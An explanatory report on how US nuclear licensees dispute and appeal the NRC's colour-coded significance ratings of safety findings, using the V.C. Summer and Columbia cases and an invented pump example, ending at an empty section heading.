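# Disputing and Appealing Regulators' Significance Ratings of Safety Findings

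## Safety findings, colour ratings and what a rating triggers

A significance rating is the grade a safety regulator gives a fault it has found, based on how much the fault matters for safety. The grade usually determines how much more inspection the operator faces, the seniority of the officials who get involved, and how the operator looks to the public. Operators therefore have good reason to dispute their grades, and regulators need a way to consider their objections. This applies to banks, mines and nuclear plants, and now to AI systems too.

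The main example here is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial nuclear reactors. Since 2000 it has inspected its licensees (the companies that hold the licences) under the Reactor Oversight Process, which divides safety into seven areas, or "cornerstones". *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists them as initiating events (things that could start an accident), mitigating systems (equipment that would stop one), barrier integrity, emergency preparedness, public radiation safety, occupational radiation safety, and security.

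The NRC gives each finding a colour. Green is the least serious, followed by White, Yellow and Red. Findings rated White or higher are called "greater-than-Green", and they are rare. According to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, inspections that year produced 376 Green findings nationwide, and the agency finalised seven greater-than-Green findings.

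### From a fault to a finding

An inspector's observation receives a colour rating only if it involves a performance deficiency that is more than minor. A performance deficiency is a licensee's failure to meet a requirement, or a standard it had set for itself, for a reason it could have foreseen and prevented. An observation that meets these conditions becomes an inspection finding, which the inspector assesses using a set of screening questions. Most findings are rated Green at this point and need no further evaluation.

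For the remaining findings, the agency's risk analysts estimate how serious the fault was, and a panel of NRC managers, the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP), chooses a preliminary colour. The licensee can respond in writing or at a regulatory conference before the panel decides the final rating, and can then appeal within the agency.

The NRC's current rules are in *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual that took effect on 18 May 2026. The chapter treats the deficiency as the cause and the broken equipment as the effect, a principle the NRC calls "subtle yet extremely important". If a safety pump doesn't work because nobody wrote a proper maintenance procedure, the missing procedure is the deficiency and the broken pump is the "degraded condition". The colour depends on how much the broken pump raised the risk above the plant's normal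 (baseline) level.

The NRC can rate the same sloppy paperwork Green if it disables a valve with two backups and Yellow if it disables something the plant badly needs. If a condition has no performance deficiency behind it, the NRC doesn't give it a colour, however dangerous it is, and has to deal with it by other means, such as a new rule.

### Risk as a number

For most equipment faults, the rise in risk is a number, and it comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA is a model of the ways an accident could unfold. Analysts start with events that could upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power or a burst pipe, and estimate how often each one happens per year. For each event they work out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors would lead to a damaged reactor core, and how probable each combination is. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths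 gives the core damage frequency (CDF):

CDF = Σ (yearly frequency of a starting event × probability of the failures that must follow it)

The analysts then rerun the model with the degraded condition included. The difference between the two results is the change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF). A second measure, large early release frequency (LERF), covers accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes early, and its thresholds are ten times lower than those for core damage.

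| Colour | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | NRC's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000,000 | very low significance |
| White | above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | above that, up to 1 in 1,000,000 | low |
| Yellow | above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | moderate |
| Red | more than 1 in 10,000 | more than 1 in 100,000 | high |

Each step covers a factor of ten, so quite large errors in the estimate may not change the colour of a finding in the middle of a band, though much smaller errors can change the colour of one near a line.

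The rating also depends on exposure time, the period in which the failed equipment could not do the job the PRA assumes it does. The NRC includes any repair time in that period. If a hypothetical pump outage raises the core damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 per year, the analyst multiplies that increase by the fraction of the year the pump was out to get the ΔCDF. At 18 days the result is just under one in a million, which is Green. At 19 days it is just over, which is White. If nobody tested the pump for a month, the licensee and the NRC have to infer when it stopped working, and they may well infer different dates.

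The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that managers should weigh qualitative considerations alongside the PRA result. NRC staff have complained, however, that some panels rely on the number alone.

### Ratings without a risk number

The NRC's numerical scale does not apply to every cornerstone, because core damage frequency cannot be used to grade a worker's excess radiation dose or a hole in a security fence. Emergency preparedness, the two kinds of radiation safety and security have their own procedures, which the agency calls "deterministic". Staff determine the colour by working through a flowchart or a set of criteria instead of estimating a probability.

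In emergency preparedness, the design of the flowchart largely determines the rating. Federal regulations set 16 planning standards. In 2023 the Commission, the appointed commissioners who head the agency, agreed that only six of them should be the focus of greater-than-Green evaluations. Staff wrote that decision into the rating procedure in May 2026, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). A licensee that falls short on one of the other ten is now much less likely to receive a rating above Green, though the shortfall itself is no different.

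Flowcharts do not end disputes either. NRC staff found that ratings were taking so long partly because it took time to agree on what the flowcharts meant. Outsiders also cannot check some of the flowcharts, because the NRC withholds its procedures for cybersecurity findings and for mock attacks on plants from the public.

### What a colour sets off

The NRC assigns each reactor to a column of a table called the Action Matrix, based on the colours of its findings and performance indicators. Performance indicators are statistics that licensees report every quarter. The current version of the matrix is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued on 14 May 2026.

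| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings the licensee identified itself | Normal ("baseline") inspection |
| 2 | One or more other Whites | Adds a follow-up inspection, procedure 95001 |
| 3 | One Yellow | Adds a broader inspection, procedure 95002; a regional head meets senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Adds procedure 95003; the licensee meets the Commission and commits to improvements in writing |
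| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Orders the plant to shut down |

The rules for White findings have loosened. Originally, two White findings in the same cornerstone put a reactor in Column 3, along with reactors that had a Yellow finding. The Commission raised the threshold to three White findings in December 2015. In 2023 it dropped the requirement that a greater-than-Green finding stay in the matrix for at least four full quarters, so a finding now leaves once the licensee passes the follow-up inspection.

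The biggest change came on 26 January 2026, when the Commission decided that Whites would no longer add up to Column 3, however many a reactor had (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The decision also means that a White the licensee identified itself no longer moves the reactor out of Column 1, although inspectors still follow it up. Licensees can now also dispute who found the problem, and the Commission told staff to define "licensee-identified" clearly.

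A long dispute delays the extra inspection but doesn't remove the earlier quarters from the record. A finding enters the matrix only when its rating is final, but the NRC then backdates it to the start of the quarter in which inspectors formally presented it to the licensee. If inspectors present a potential White in May and the agency confirms it in August, the reactor counts as having a White from 1 April.

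### Why licensees fight White ratings

White is the lowest rating above Green, and the NRC now describes it as "low" significance, but licensees still contest it hard. The best account of this is *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment* (Benner, Collins and colleagues, 2013), a review of the whole programme requested by the Commission. All six reviewers worked for the NRC and were independent only in the sense that none of them had built the programme or recently run it. They read 22 earlier assessments and interviewed agency staff, industry representatives and public interest groups.

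People on both sides said that the resources used on findings near the Green/White line can be excessive. One person described cases with 20 to 40 people involved, and licensees building mock-ups that cost millions. One comment from NRC staff was that licensees "fight White findings in PRA space", which takes up staff time, when the follow-up inspection would take only 40 hours. The agency's estimate at the time was also 40 hours for each White finding, compared with 200 for a Column 3 inspection and 3,000 for a Column 4 inspection.

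The comparison is a little unfair to the licensees. The 40 hours covered only direct inspection, not the NRC's preparation and paperwork or the licensee's work, which included analysing what caused the fault. More importantly, under the 2013 rules the first White left a reactor one finding away from Column 3, so a licensee that fought it was also trying to keep the next finding from moving the reactor there.

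The two sides agreed about the cost of disputes but not about who was to blame. NRC staff tended to think that licensees would challenge any White, whatever it meant for their column. Some licensees thought that the agency leaned towards White and treated a White as if the plant had become unsafe. One complained that 75 Green findings at a plant were apparently fine while a single White brought far more "heat". All of this comes from interviews, and Benner and colleagues did not total the cost of the disputes, so it is good evidence that people in the system saw a problem but weaker evidence of its size.

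They recommended that the NRC review the rule that put reactors with two Whites in Column 3. Whites no longer accumulate, which removes one of the main reasons for disputing them. If that reason was the important one, disputes over White findings should become less common, but the new matrix has been in force for less than five months, too short a time to tell.

Another reason is that a White makes a plant stand out from its peers, and the new rules do little to change that. One person told the 2013 group that a single White could put a plant in the "bottom quartile" of performance. Recent figures suggest that understates it. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and only five in the second, each with one or two items of low significance to resolve. A reactor with one White was therefore in the bottom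 6% or so. Licensees can now avoid this by finding the fault first, but not if an NRC inspector finds it.

The extra inspection may also start to look larger, because baseline inspection hours fall by 38% under changes described in the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency also revised procedure 95001 in May, so the 40-hour figure from 2013 may be out of date.

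### Three senses of "contestable"

Contesting a rating can mean any of three things, and a rating can be contestable in one sense but not in another.

Calling a rating open to dispute may mean that the licensee can take its objection to someone who has to consider it. NRC ratings above Green are largely open to dispute in this sense, because the agency must offer the licensee a hearing or the chance to reply in writing before the rating becomes final, and the licensee can appeal afterwards.

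They may mean that evidence could settle the dispute. Whether it could depends on what is disputed. Test records and maintenance logs may well show how long a pump was out of service, but they probably won't establish how often a rare flood will reach the pump room. Some of the people Benner and colleagues interviewed said that flooding analyses were full of uncertainty and that decision-makers treated the results as absolute anyway. Suppose the reasonable estimates of ΔCDF for a finding run from one in two million to one in 200,000. The Green/White line falls within that range, so both sides can submit analyses for months without establishing which side of the line the finding is on.

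Or they may mean that the agency will change the rating if the licensee turns out to be right. Being right is not always enough, because the NRC decides on the "best available information", which it defines as information that is accessible, applicable and ready for use at the time of the review. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying an issue. If a licensee can't produce the information it needs within a reasonable period, the panel goes ahead without it, so a better, correct analysis that arrives a few months later may be too late. Filing an appeal does not suspend the rating, and the finding continues to count in the Action Matrix until the NRC tells the licensee in writing that the colour has changed.

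## Disputing a preliminary rating: the regulatory conference

A licensee that disputes a preliminary greater-than-Green rating can present new facts, question the assumptions in the risk estimate, or argue that staff misapplied their own criteria. It can do this in writing or at a regulatory conference, a meeting with NRC managers that the public can usually watch.

The detailed steps are in the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), an attachment to the rating procedure.

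### From the review board to a proposed colour

A finding that inspectors can't screen as Green normally goes first to an Inspection Finding Review Board. At this internal meeting, staff agree on what the licensee did wrong, which requirement it may have violated, and how and by when analysts will estimate the finding's significance. Staff don't need a detailed risk estimate yet. The board's chair then tells the licensee's senior managers that the NRC is analysing the finding further and asks for an open exchange of information.

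The period before the preliminary rating is the least formal stage of a dispute. The agency's risk analysts talk often with the licensee's engineers while preparing their estimate. Staff must also document for the panel where the licensee's analysis differs from theirs and why they accepted or rejected it. Once the preliminary rating is public, new information has to come through the conference or correspondence on the public docket, and informal contact is limited to scheduling and clarifications.

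For an equipment fault, a senior reactor analyst estimates the ΔCDF, and one other qualified analyst reviews the work. The estimate has to include a list of "influential assumptions", meaning assumptions that strongly affect the result but that nobody can pin to a single value. The NRC gives examples:

- exposure time
- the chance that the same fault would also disable the backup equipment
- credit for operators getting the equipment working again
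- the probability of human error
- how often the starting events happen

The analyst reruns the estimate with other reasonable values for each of these. The NRC accepts that the reruns may produce different colours. Licensees tend to dispute these same items.

The review panel, the SERP, then decides on a preliminary rating. It has four voting members. One, the sponsor, is a manager from the office that carried out the inspection and has normally also chaired the review board. The others come from the headquarters division that runs the oversight programme, a headquarters technical division, and the Office of Enforcement. Each must have completed an online course on basic PRA and decision-making.

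The members decide by consensus, which the NRC takes to mean that all of them at least generally accept the outcome. If they can't agree, they write one-page statements of their positions and meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still disagree after that, the matter goes to more senior managers. For a straightforward White finding, the members can agree by email without meeting.

If the assumptions are so uncertain that the result could cross several thresholds, the panel can issue a preliminary rating of "greater-than-Green" instead of a specific colour and tell the licensee what information would narrow the rating down. If the panel decides on Green, that rating is final at once.

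### The licensee's choice

The preliminary letter must explain the proposed rating well enough for the licensee to work out what further information might change it. The letter doesn't include the panel's worksheet, so the licensee doesn't see where staff recorded their response to the licensee's earlier arguments.

The licensee should tell the NRC within 10 days how it plans to respond, and complete the response within 40 days of receiving the letter.

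| Licensee's reply | What happens next | Right to appeal the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory conference | Licensee sends its technical material at least seven days ahead, then meets the NRC | Yes, on limited grounds |
| Written response | Licensee puts its case on the public docket | Yes, on limited grounds |
| Neither | The proposed colour becomes final | No |

If the preliminary rating was only "greater-than-Green" and the licensee doesn't reply, the panel has to meet again and choose a colour.

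The NRC can also make a "choice call", in which the sponsor phones the licensee before drafting the preliminary letter and asks whether it wants to respond. If the licensee doesn't, the agency goes straight to the final letter and records that the licensee agreed.

Accepting a preliminary rating is quick, but the licensee gives up its right to appeal. A licensee that hasn't yet decided whether the NRC is wrong therefore has a reason to submit a response.

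### At the conference

The conference has a set order. An NRC official opens it by explaining that the agency hasn't yet decided how significant the finding is or whether the licensee violated a requirement. Staff describe the finding and the assumptions behind the proposed rating. The licensee then explains where it agrees and disagrees, in enough detail for the NRC to understand its reasons, and the official sums up the differences.

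The NRC and the licensee then discuss the possible violation. The licensee can describe what it did immediately to limit the consequences, but the NRC leaves discussion of long-term repairs for other meetings, because a good repair doesn't make the original fault less serious. Before the conference ends, the NRC staff meet privately to decide whether they need anything else from the licensee.

Members of the public can watch and record an open conference and ask staff questions afterwards, but they can't take part in it. The NRC closes conferences about security findings to the public. Conferences can be short. For example, the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2023) allotted two hours to one on a proposed Yellow rating at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina.

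Unlike a court hearing, a regulatory conference has no neutral judge. The panel members who will make the final decision, or their stand-ins, must attend in person or remotely, and they hold the same positions as the managers who approved the preliminary rating. Anything an NRC employee says at the conference is that person's own view and doesn't bind the agency.

After the conference, the regional office reviews what the licensee submitted and sends the panel members a summary. If staff propose changing the finding's characterisation, the panel has to approve the outcome again, although staff can lower a finding to Green without another panel meeting. If staff conclude that no change is needed, they can proceed to the final letter without a new vote. The office that proposed the rating is therefore also the first to judge the licensee's case against it. This makes it harder for the licensee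 to get a fresh look at the rating, although the panel members will have heard its case in person.

In the final letter, the NRC has to explain why it didn't adopt the licensee's arguments from the conference. Headquarters reviews every final letter for a Yellow or Red finding, and reviews letters for White findings when the panel asks.

### Best available information and the 255-day goal

The NRC rates findings on the "best available information", which in practice means the best information that either side has ready when the NRC needs to decide. Staff can propose a Yellow while an important calculation is missing, and drop it later if the licensee does the calculation. A licensee with work still under way has to tell the NRC what is coming and when. The agency will consider the work if it arrives within "a reasonable period of time", which the NRC does not define as a number of days.

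The main pressure on that period is the NRC's 255-day goal, which the panel's worksheet divides into stages. Inspectors should formally present the performance deficiency to the licensee by day 120, and the agency should issue the preliminary rating by day 165, which leaves 90 days for the dispute. If the licensee uses all of its 40 days, the staff have about 50 to review its evidence, get any change approved and write the letter.

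The NRC often misses its 255-day goal. In 2022, NRC staff reviewed 17 potentially greater-than-Green findings that had entered the process since the start of 2018, and 11 had taken longer than that. The staff left out several findings from late 2022 that they had finished on time, so the share of late findings was somewhat lower than this suggests.

They found no single cause. They listed five contributing ones:

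- the time it took to define the performance deficiency
- investigations outside the rating process
- issues that were the first of their kind
- the time it took to agree on how to read the flowcharts
- the time it took to review additional information from licensees

Only the last of these results directly from licensees disputing ratings. The staff did not say how much of the delay each cause accounted for, so the review doesn't show that disputes are the main reason ratings run late.

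After the review, the staff made five recommendations. The most consequential was to stop counting time when the NRC has to pause a finding for a regulatory reason outside the oversight programme. The others were clearer guidance on managing findings in every cornerstone, fuller timeliness sections on the internal forms, a warning category in the tracking system, and a reminder to use the best available information at each stage.

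The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, agreed that pausing the clock could be appropriate. It wanted the NRC to consider more grounds for a pause, including technically complex cases for which the panel holds an extra planning meeting. The NRC had also proposed extending the goal to 280 days, but the goal is still 255 days in the 2026 procedure.

A pause makes the statistics fairer to the staff, but the licensee waits just as long. The NRC also colour-codes its own timeliness, which was Yellow in its results for 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 result was due to three late ratings at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

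### How new evidence moves a colour: an invented example

Suppose a pump fails, and while it is out of service the plant's core damage frequency is higher by 3 in 100,000 per year. The NRC thinks the pump was out for 30 days. This case is invented, but the arithmetic is the kind that an analyst would do:

ΔCDF = 3 in 100,000 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 2.5 in a million

That is White, because the threshold between Green and White is one in a million. The licensee has two obvious ways to get below the threshold, and it can combine them.

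| What the licensee shows | ΔCDF | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.5 in a million | White |
| The pump was out for only 10 days | 0.8 in a million | Green |
| Operators would have recovered the pump 70% of the time | 0.7 in a million | Green |
| The pump was out for 20 days, and operators would have recovered it 40% of the time | just under 1 in a million | Green |

The 10-day argument concerns when the pump failed. The pump may have passed a test 30 days before inspectors found it broken, and the NRC may have assumed that it failed right after the test. If maintenance records show that a worker damaged a seal 10 days before the discovery, the exposure time and the risk both fall by two-thirds. An exposure time under about 12 days would be enough to lower the rating.

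The recovery argument is hypothetical. If operators could have restarted the pump 70% of the time, the analyst multiplies 2.5 by 0.3, the fraction of the time it would have stayed failed. Any recovery rate above about 60% would bring the result down to Green. As evidence, the licensee might point to a written procedure, an alarm, or tools stored near the pump.

However, the calculation assumes that operators could recover the pump in every accident that matters, and the NRC could reasonably challenge that. If half the risk came from fires that would keep operators out of the pump room, the 70% would apply only to the other half. The result would be about 1.6 in a million, so the finding would stay White even if the NRC accepted the licensee's figure.

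The last row of the table shows why licensees bring several arguments at once. Neither 20 days nor a 40% recovery rate is enough alone (they give about 1.6 and 1.5 in a million), but together they barely reach Green. A result that close to the threshold is easy to challenge, since one more day would push it back over. New evidence can also hurt the licensee. If the records showed that the pump had been out for more than about 122 days, the same formula would give a Yellow.

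### V.C. Summer: a Yellow that became White

V.C. Summer's operator, Dominion Energy, won a dispute in 2023 with an argument much like the recovery argument above. The plant has two emergency diesel generators in case it loses outside power. On 2 November 2022, during a 24-hour test, operators noticed a small fuel leak on one of them. The leak grew over several hours until they stopped the engine and found a crack running 140 degrees around a fuel pipe.

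Fuel pipes or fittings on the plant's generators had also cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Maintenance staff had replaced the broken parts each time, but the licensee had never corrected the underlying weakness, and the NRC treated that failure as the performance deficiency. The NRC proposed a Yellow rating in its letter of 4 October 2023, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023). Most of the estimated risk came from fires that would cut off the normal power supply while the other generator was also unavailable.

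Dominion accepted the violation but disputed the rating. Its technical case is in Carr's *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (2023), a submission from the company's chief nuclear officer that included a 263-page consultant's report. The consultants made two assumptions that were worse for Dominion than the NRC's. They put the exposure time at 169 days, compared with the NRC's 162, by counting back through the generator's run hours until they reached 24, the length of time it was supposed to be able to run. They also assumed that the generator would run for six hours before failing, while the NRC had allowed nine hours for the last part of the period.

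The disagreement was about how much those six hours of generator operation would have reduced the risk. While it ran, the generator could have powered an electric pump that fed water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The plant would have lost all its main power later, after some of the heat had been removed, and operators would have had more time to connect portable pumps and generators. US plants had bought this equipment after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but Summer's risk model didn't yet include it.

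The NRC had given no credit for the portable equipment in accidents where the plant lost power and its steam-driven feedwater pump also failed, because it thought the reactor core would be damaged before operators could set the equipment up. The consultants calculated that operators would have 5.5 hours to get water flowing, even if the pump failed immediately. They assumed operators could have the equipment in place within about three hours.

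The conference took place on 13 November, 40 days after the preliminary letter. On 21 December the NRC lowered the rating to White in another letter, also titled *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023). Staff agreed that the heat calculation was realistic and noted that nobody had completed one when they made their own estimate. Dominion's results also matched the NRC's model for the accidents in which the agency had already credited the portable equipment. Staff accepted the analysis only for this failure and these plant conditions, so another licensee can't simply reuse it.

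In its public announcement, the NRC (2023) attributed the change to an analysis showing that the generator could run for six hours in an emergency. This explanation slightly simplifies the dispute, because the NRC's original estimate had already allowed for some running time. The new evidence was the calculation of how much that time would help.

Evidence could settle much of this dispute, because engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor heats up and check each other's results. The estimate also depended on how reliably operators would set up portable equipment during a fire and a blackout, which is harder to check. The NRC reviewed and accepted that part too.

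The change from Yellow to White put the reactor in Column 2 instead of Column 3, which meant a smaller follow-up inspection. The formal dispute took 78 days from the preliminary letter to the final one, compared with 336 days from the failure to the preliminary letter.

The same plant had a Yellow lowered to White once before, under a different owner, South Carolina Electric & Gas. Workers discovered that a valve on the steam-driven emergency feedwater pump had been closed for 48 days in August and September 2000, which made the pump unusable. According to the NRC announcement, the agency changed the rating after evaluating risk information from the company. The final letter, the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation*, still gives the outage as 48 days, so the lower rating did not result from a shorter exposure time. In both cases the licensee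 got the rating lowered by one level, but it remained above Green.

### V.C. Summer in 2026: a White that appears to have held

In its most recent dispute at Summer, Dominion seems to have replied in writing instead of at a conference. On 31 March 2026 the NRC proposed a White for a finding involving the steam-driven feedwater pump. Dominion told the agency on 9 April, within the 10 days allowed, how it intended to respond. With the written reply that followed, Carr included an analysis of binding in the linkage of the pump's governor valve, which controls the steam supply, and an evaluation of the pump's performance in a November 2025 test.

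The agency then opened a White finding in the same cornerstone in a report of 29 June, according to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter about a follow-up inspection. This is almost certainly the same finding, because the June report's number directly follows the March report's. The reports are 90 days apart, exactly the time the NRC's schedule allows between a preliminary and a final rating.

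Summer already had another White finding, for failing to maintain the part of the same pump that shuts it down if it spins too fast. Inspectors were satisfied with the repairs and closed that finding on 2 June. The reactor could then have left Column 2, but the second White kept it there.

### Columbia: disputing a flowchart

The dispute at the Columbia plant in Washington State was about a rating that did not come from a risk model. On 28 May 2021, workers were grinding the inside of a contaminated pipe when their glove bag, a sealed enclosure meant to keep radioactive dust out of the air, failed. Two workers received internal radiation doses above 0.7 rem. The highest total dose was 1.3 rem, below the regulatory limit of 5 rem.

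The NRC proposed a White rating in January 2022, and the licensee, Energy Northwest, argued for Green at a conference on 1 March. The NRC answered those arguments in its final letter, *Columbia Generating Station* (2023).

Staff had used the occupational radiation safety flowchart to rate the finding. Nobody had exceeded the dose limit, so the rating depended on whether there had been a "substantial potential" for someone to exceed it. If there had been, the flowchart led to a White rating.

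Energy Northwest said there had not, because other protections were in place. It pointed to the glove bag, to a radiation technician at the job who, it said, had ordered the workers to stop, to a supervisor watching remotely, and to devices that transmitted the workers' dose readings. The NRC replied that the glove bag had failed, that neither the technician nor the supervisor had prevented the workers' mistakes, and that the supervisor couldn't speak to the workers directly. It added that the devices couldn't measure radioactive material that the workers had breathed in, which was the problem in this case.

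The NRC then estimated how close the workers had come to the limit. It calculated that another five minutes in the area could have taken them over 5 rem, or only two and a half minutes using the licensee's own estimate of how long it took to leave. The licensee's calculations supported these figures, and staff thought slightly slower work could easily have added that much time.

A licensee disputing a PRA result could have asked how likely the workers were to stay those extra minutes. A probability of one in ten would have cut the estimated risk by a factor of ten and perhaps changed the colour. On the flowchart, the probability counts only if it persuades staff that the potential was not "substantial", so Energy Northwest had to argue about whether each protection had worked and what "substantial" meant. These arguments need no risk model, and anyone who reads the letter can follow them.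 But no calculation could show either side to be wrong about "substantial", and a partly successful argument doesn't move the rating closer to Green.

Energy Northwest accepted one of the three alleged violations but asked the NRC to reword it, and the NRC did. It disputed the other two by citing a technician's statement, made after the event, about radiation levels in the general work area. The NRC replied that the relevant measurement was the one taken 30 centimetres from the pipe, which the last documented survey had put above the level at which workers needed continuous supervision, and it kept the White rating.

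The final letter came 15 months after the conference, mostly because information the licensee presented there led the NRC's Office of Investigations to open an investigation, which ran from 6 April 2022 to 9 March 2023. The investigators found no deliberate wrongdoing. The rating staff then needed another 12 weeks to finish.

The NRC also used the investigators' records against the licensee, arguing that workers had not known about any stop-work order, because they were already leaving when someone asked to check them for contamination. While reviewing those records, staff identified another finding, which they handled separately.

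The NRC issued the final White rating on 1 June 2023 and counted it from the fourth quarter of 2021. When it issued the rating, two years after the workers had opened the pipe, the follow-up inspection had not yet taken place.

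## Appealing a final rating inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

After the NRC issues a final White, Yellow or Red rating, the licensee can ask the agency to lower it. The rules for these appeals are in an attachment to the rating procedure, and the NRC (2024) last revised that attachment in November 2024. The agency rewrote much of the rating procedure in spring 2026, but its *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) doesn't list the attachment among the revised documents. The 2024 version was still current on 28 August, when the NRC (2026) updated the manual's table of contents.

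A licensee can appeal a final rating only if it attended a conference or replied in writing to the preliminary rating, and the NRC has warned licensees of this in preliminary letters. In the final letter, the NRC tells the licensee either that it has 30 days to appeal or that it can't.

### Deadlines, panel and outcomes

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The licensee files its appeal | 30 days from the date of the final letter |
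| The NRC decides whether the appeal qualifies for review | 30 days from receiving it |
| The NRC reviews the appeal and sends its decision | 45 days from accepting it |

The licensee sends its appeal to the regional administrator, who heads the NRC region that inspected the plant, or to the director of a headquarters office if that office ran the inspection. The same official decides whether the appeal qualifies. If it doesn't, the rejection letter should explain which criteria the licensee failed to meet and why.

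An appeal that used every day allowed would take 105 days. If the NRC had also met its 255-day goal for the original rating, the dispute would end about a year after the agency identified the issue. The rating stays in force during the appeal, so the licensee may finish the follow-up inspection before learning whether it was needed.

If the appeal qualifies, the regional administrator chooses a panel of at least two technical experts and an enforcement specialist. The experts should have experience in risk analysis, and typically one comes from the region that issued the rating and the other from headquarters. Only one panel member must be new to the case, so on a panel of three, the other two could have worked on the rating under review.

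The licensee can ask for a public meeting within 15 days of learning that the NRC has accepted its appeal, but it should present only information that was in its appeal letter. The panel works only from documents on the public docket or otherwise publicly available, and can recommend one of three outcomes:

- leaving the rating as it is
- giving a more detailed justification for it
- changing it, either down or up

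A licensee that appeals a White rating could end up with a Yellow. A ruling that staff explained the rating badly is also a poor result for the licensee, because staff can correct the problem by explaining the rating better.

The appeal panel reports to the SERP, which approved the original rating. The SERP then gives its view to the regional administrator and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who must agree on the outcome and get approval from the director of the Office of Enforcement. The licensee can't appeal that outcome any further within the process.

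These later steps can take about 28 of the 45 calendar days. The SERP has 10 working days to consider the panel's conclusions and 5 more to report, and the senior officials then have another 5. If they all use their full time, the appeal panel has only 17 days. The public meeting could fall on day 15.

### The three grounds

The NRC reviews an appeal only if the licensee's argument falls under one of three grounds. The examples here are invented.

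| Ground | An argument that should qualify | A similar one that shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not follow the rating guidance, or did not justify the rating | Staff rated a fault during a shutdown using the procedure for plants at full power | Staff used the right procedure and explained a debatable choice within it |
| Staff did not consider actual equipment or procedures that the licensee had pointed out | The licensee described a backup pump at the conference, and staff ignored it | The licensee first mentioned the pump after the final letter |
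| The licensee has new information that it had told the NRC was coming | Laboratory results on a broken seal, which the licensee announced at the conference | Results from a test that the licensee ordered after losing |

On the second ground, the equipment has to exist and the NRC has to be able to verify it, so a plan to install a backup pump wouldn't count.

The third ground for appeal, new information, helps the licensee mainly if staff issued the final rating too early or overlooked information they had received. The licensee should have submitted the information within a period agreed with staff. If it did, staff would normally have considered it before issuing the rating, leaving the licensee nothing new to raise.

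The main critique of these rules comes from the industry. In *Request for Changes to the Significance Determination Appeal Process* (2019), Jennifer Uhle, a vice president of the trade body NEI, asked the NRC to widen its appeal process. She argued that licensees would rarely have anything new to bring to an appeal because they were unlikely to hold back useful information at a conference. She found only one case in which the NRC had reconsidered an appeal because of new information. In that case, at Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2007, Duke showed that the information had still been under development when it first appealed. The NRC reviewed the case and kept its rating.

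Information that the licensee unexpectedly discovers after the final rating isn't grounds for appeal, even if it shows the rating is wrong. The NRC could still choose to consider it, but the licensee has no right to a review.

### Why risk-model assumptions can't be appealed

Under an important exception to the first ground, a licensee cannot appeal the "staff's choice of probabilistic risk modeling assumptions" if staff documented why they kept those assumptions despite the licensee's disagreement. On this point, a licensee can challenge whether staff gave reasons, but not whether its own assumption was better.

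In the invented pump case, the finding would stay White if operators could recover the pump 55% of the time, but would become Green at 65%. Suppose the licensee argues for 65% and staff write down why they prefer 55%. The licensee can't appeal, even though the choice between two fairly similar numbers decided the colour. It might have an appeal if staff had never answered its argument, or had ignored a written recovery procedure it had shown them, because the procedure is a fact about the plant.

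Licensees therefore have a reason to challenge each important assumption separately before the final rating, because staff must then answer each one. However, the appeal rules don't specify where staff must document their reasons, so the reasons may be in the SERP's worksheet, which the licensee doesn't see. The NRC (2002) version of the rules was a little clearer, requiring that the documented basis for a rating let a knowledgeable reader reconstruct the staff's logic. The current version omits this and requires only that the final letter "broadly responds" to the licensee's information.

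The main argument for the exclusion is speed. The NRC told its staff in 2005 to finish ratings promptly so that it could direct resources to licensees with relatively weak performance. A rating that arrives two years late is much less useful for this. In the appeal rules, the agency also tells staff to guard against an appeal becoming "a protracted review requiring extensive staff resources".

Disputes over modelling could easily drag on, because each side can rerun its own model with different inputs as often as it likes. The NRC's risk models, known as SPAR models, are separate from the licensees' models, as a speaker explained in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). By the time a licensee appeals, staff have already reviewed the assumptions and heard the licensee's objections, so an appeal panel might simply replace one reasonable number with another.

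Appeals on assumptions could also lower ratings overall, even if panels judged every case fairly. Licensees can appeal only to reduce a rating, so they would ask panels to reopen assumptions that made the risk look too high, and nobody would challenge those that made it look too low.

The argument against the exclusion is that assumptions often determine a finding's colour, as the NRC's own reruns can show. Uhle complained that licensees could not bring substantive challenges to the staff's analysis. Since they normally make their full case at the conference, she said, this left the appeal process "moot". She saw no legal reason for the limit, as the NRC has wide discretion over how it hears appeals.

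The exclusion is easier to defend when evidence can't settle the question, as with the yearly probability of a rare flood, than when engineers can check the answer. If staff had rejected Dominion's heat calculation in the 2023 V.C. Summer dispute and documented their reasons, Dominion would probably have had no ground for appeal, even though another engineer could have checked the result. The NRC could allow appeals over checkable errors without reopening every assumption, but its current rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

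The exclusion also applies only to probabilistic assumptions, so a licensee whose rating came from a flowchart, as at Columbia, can argue on appeal that staff misread the flowchart. In this respect, ratings without a risk number are easier to appeal.

### How the rules changed between 2005 and 2024

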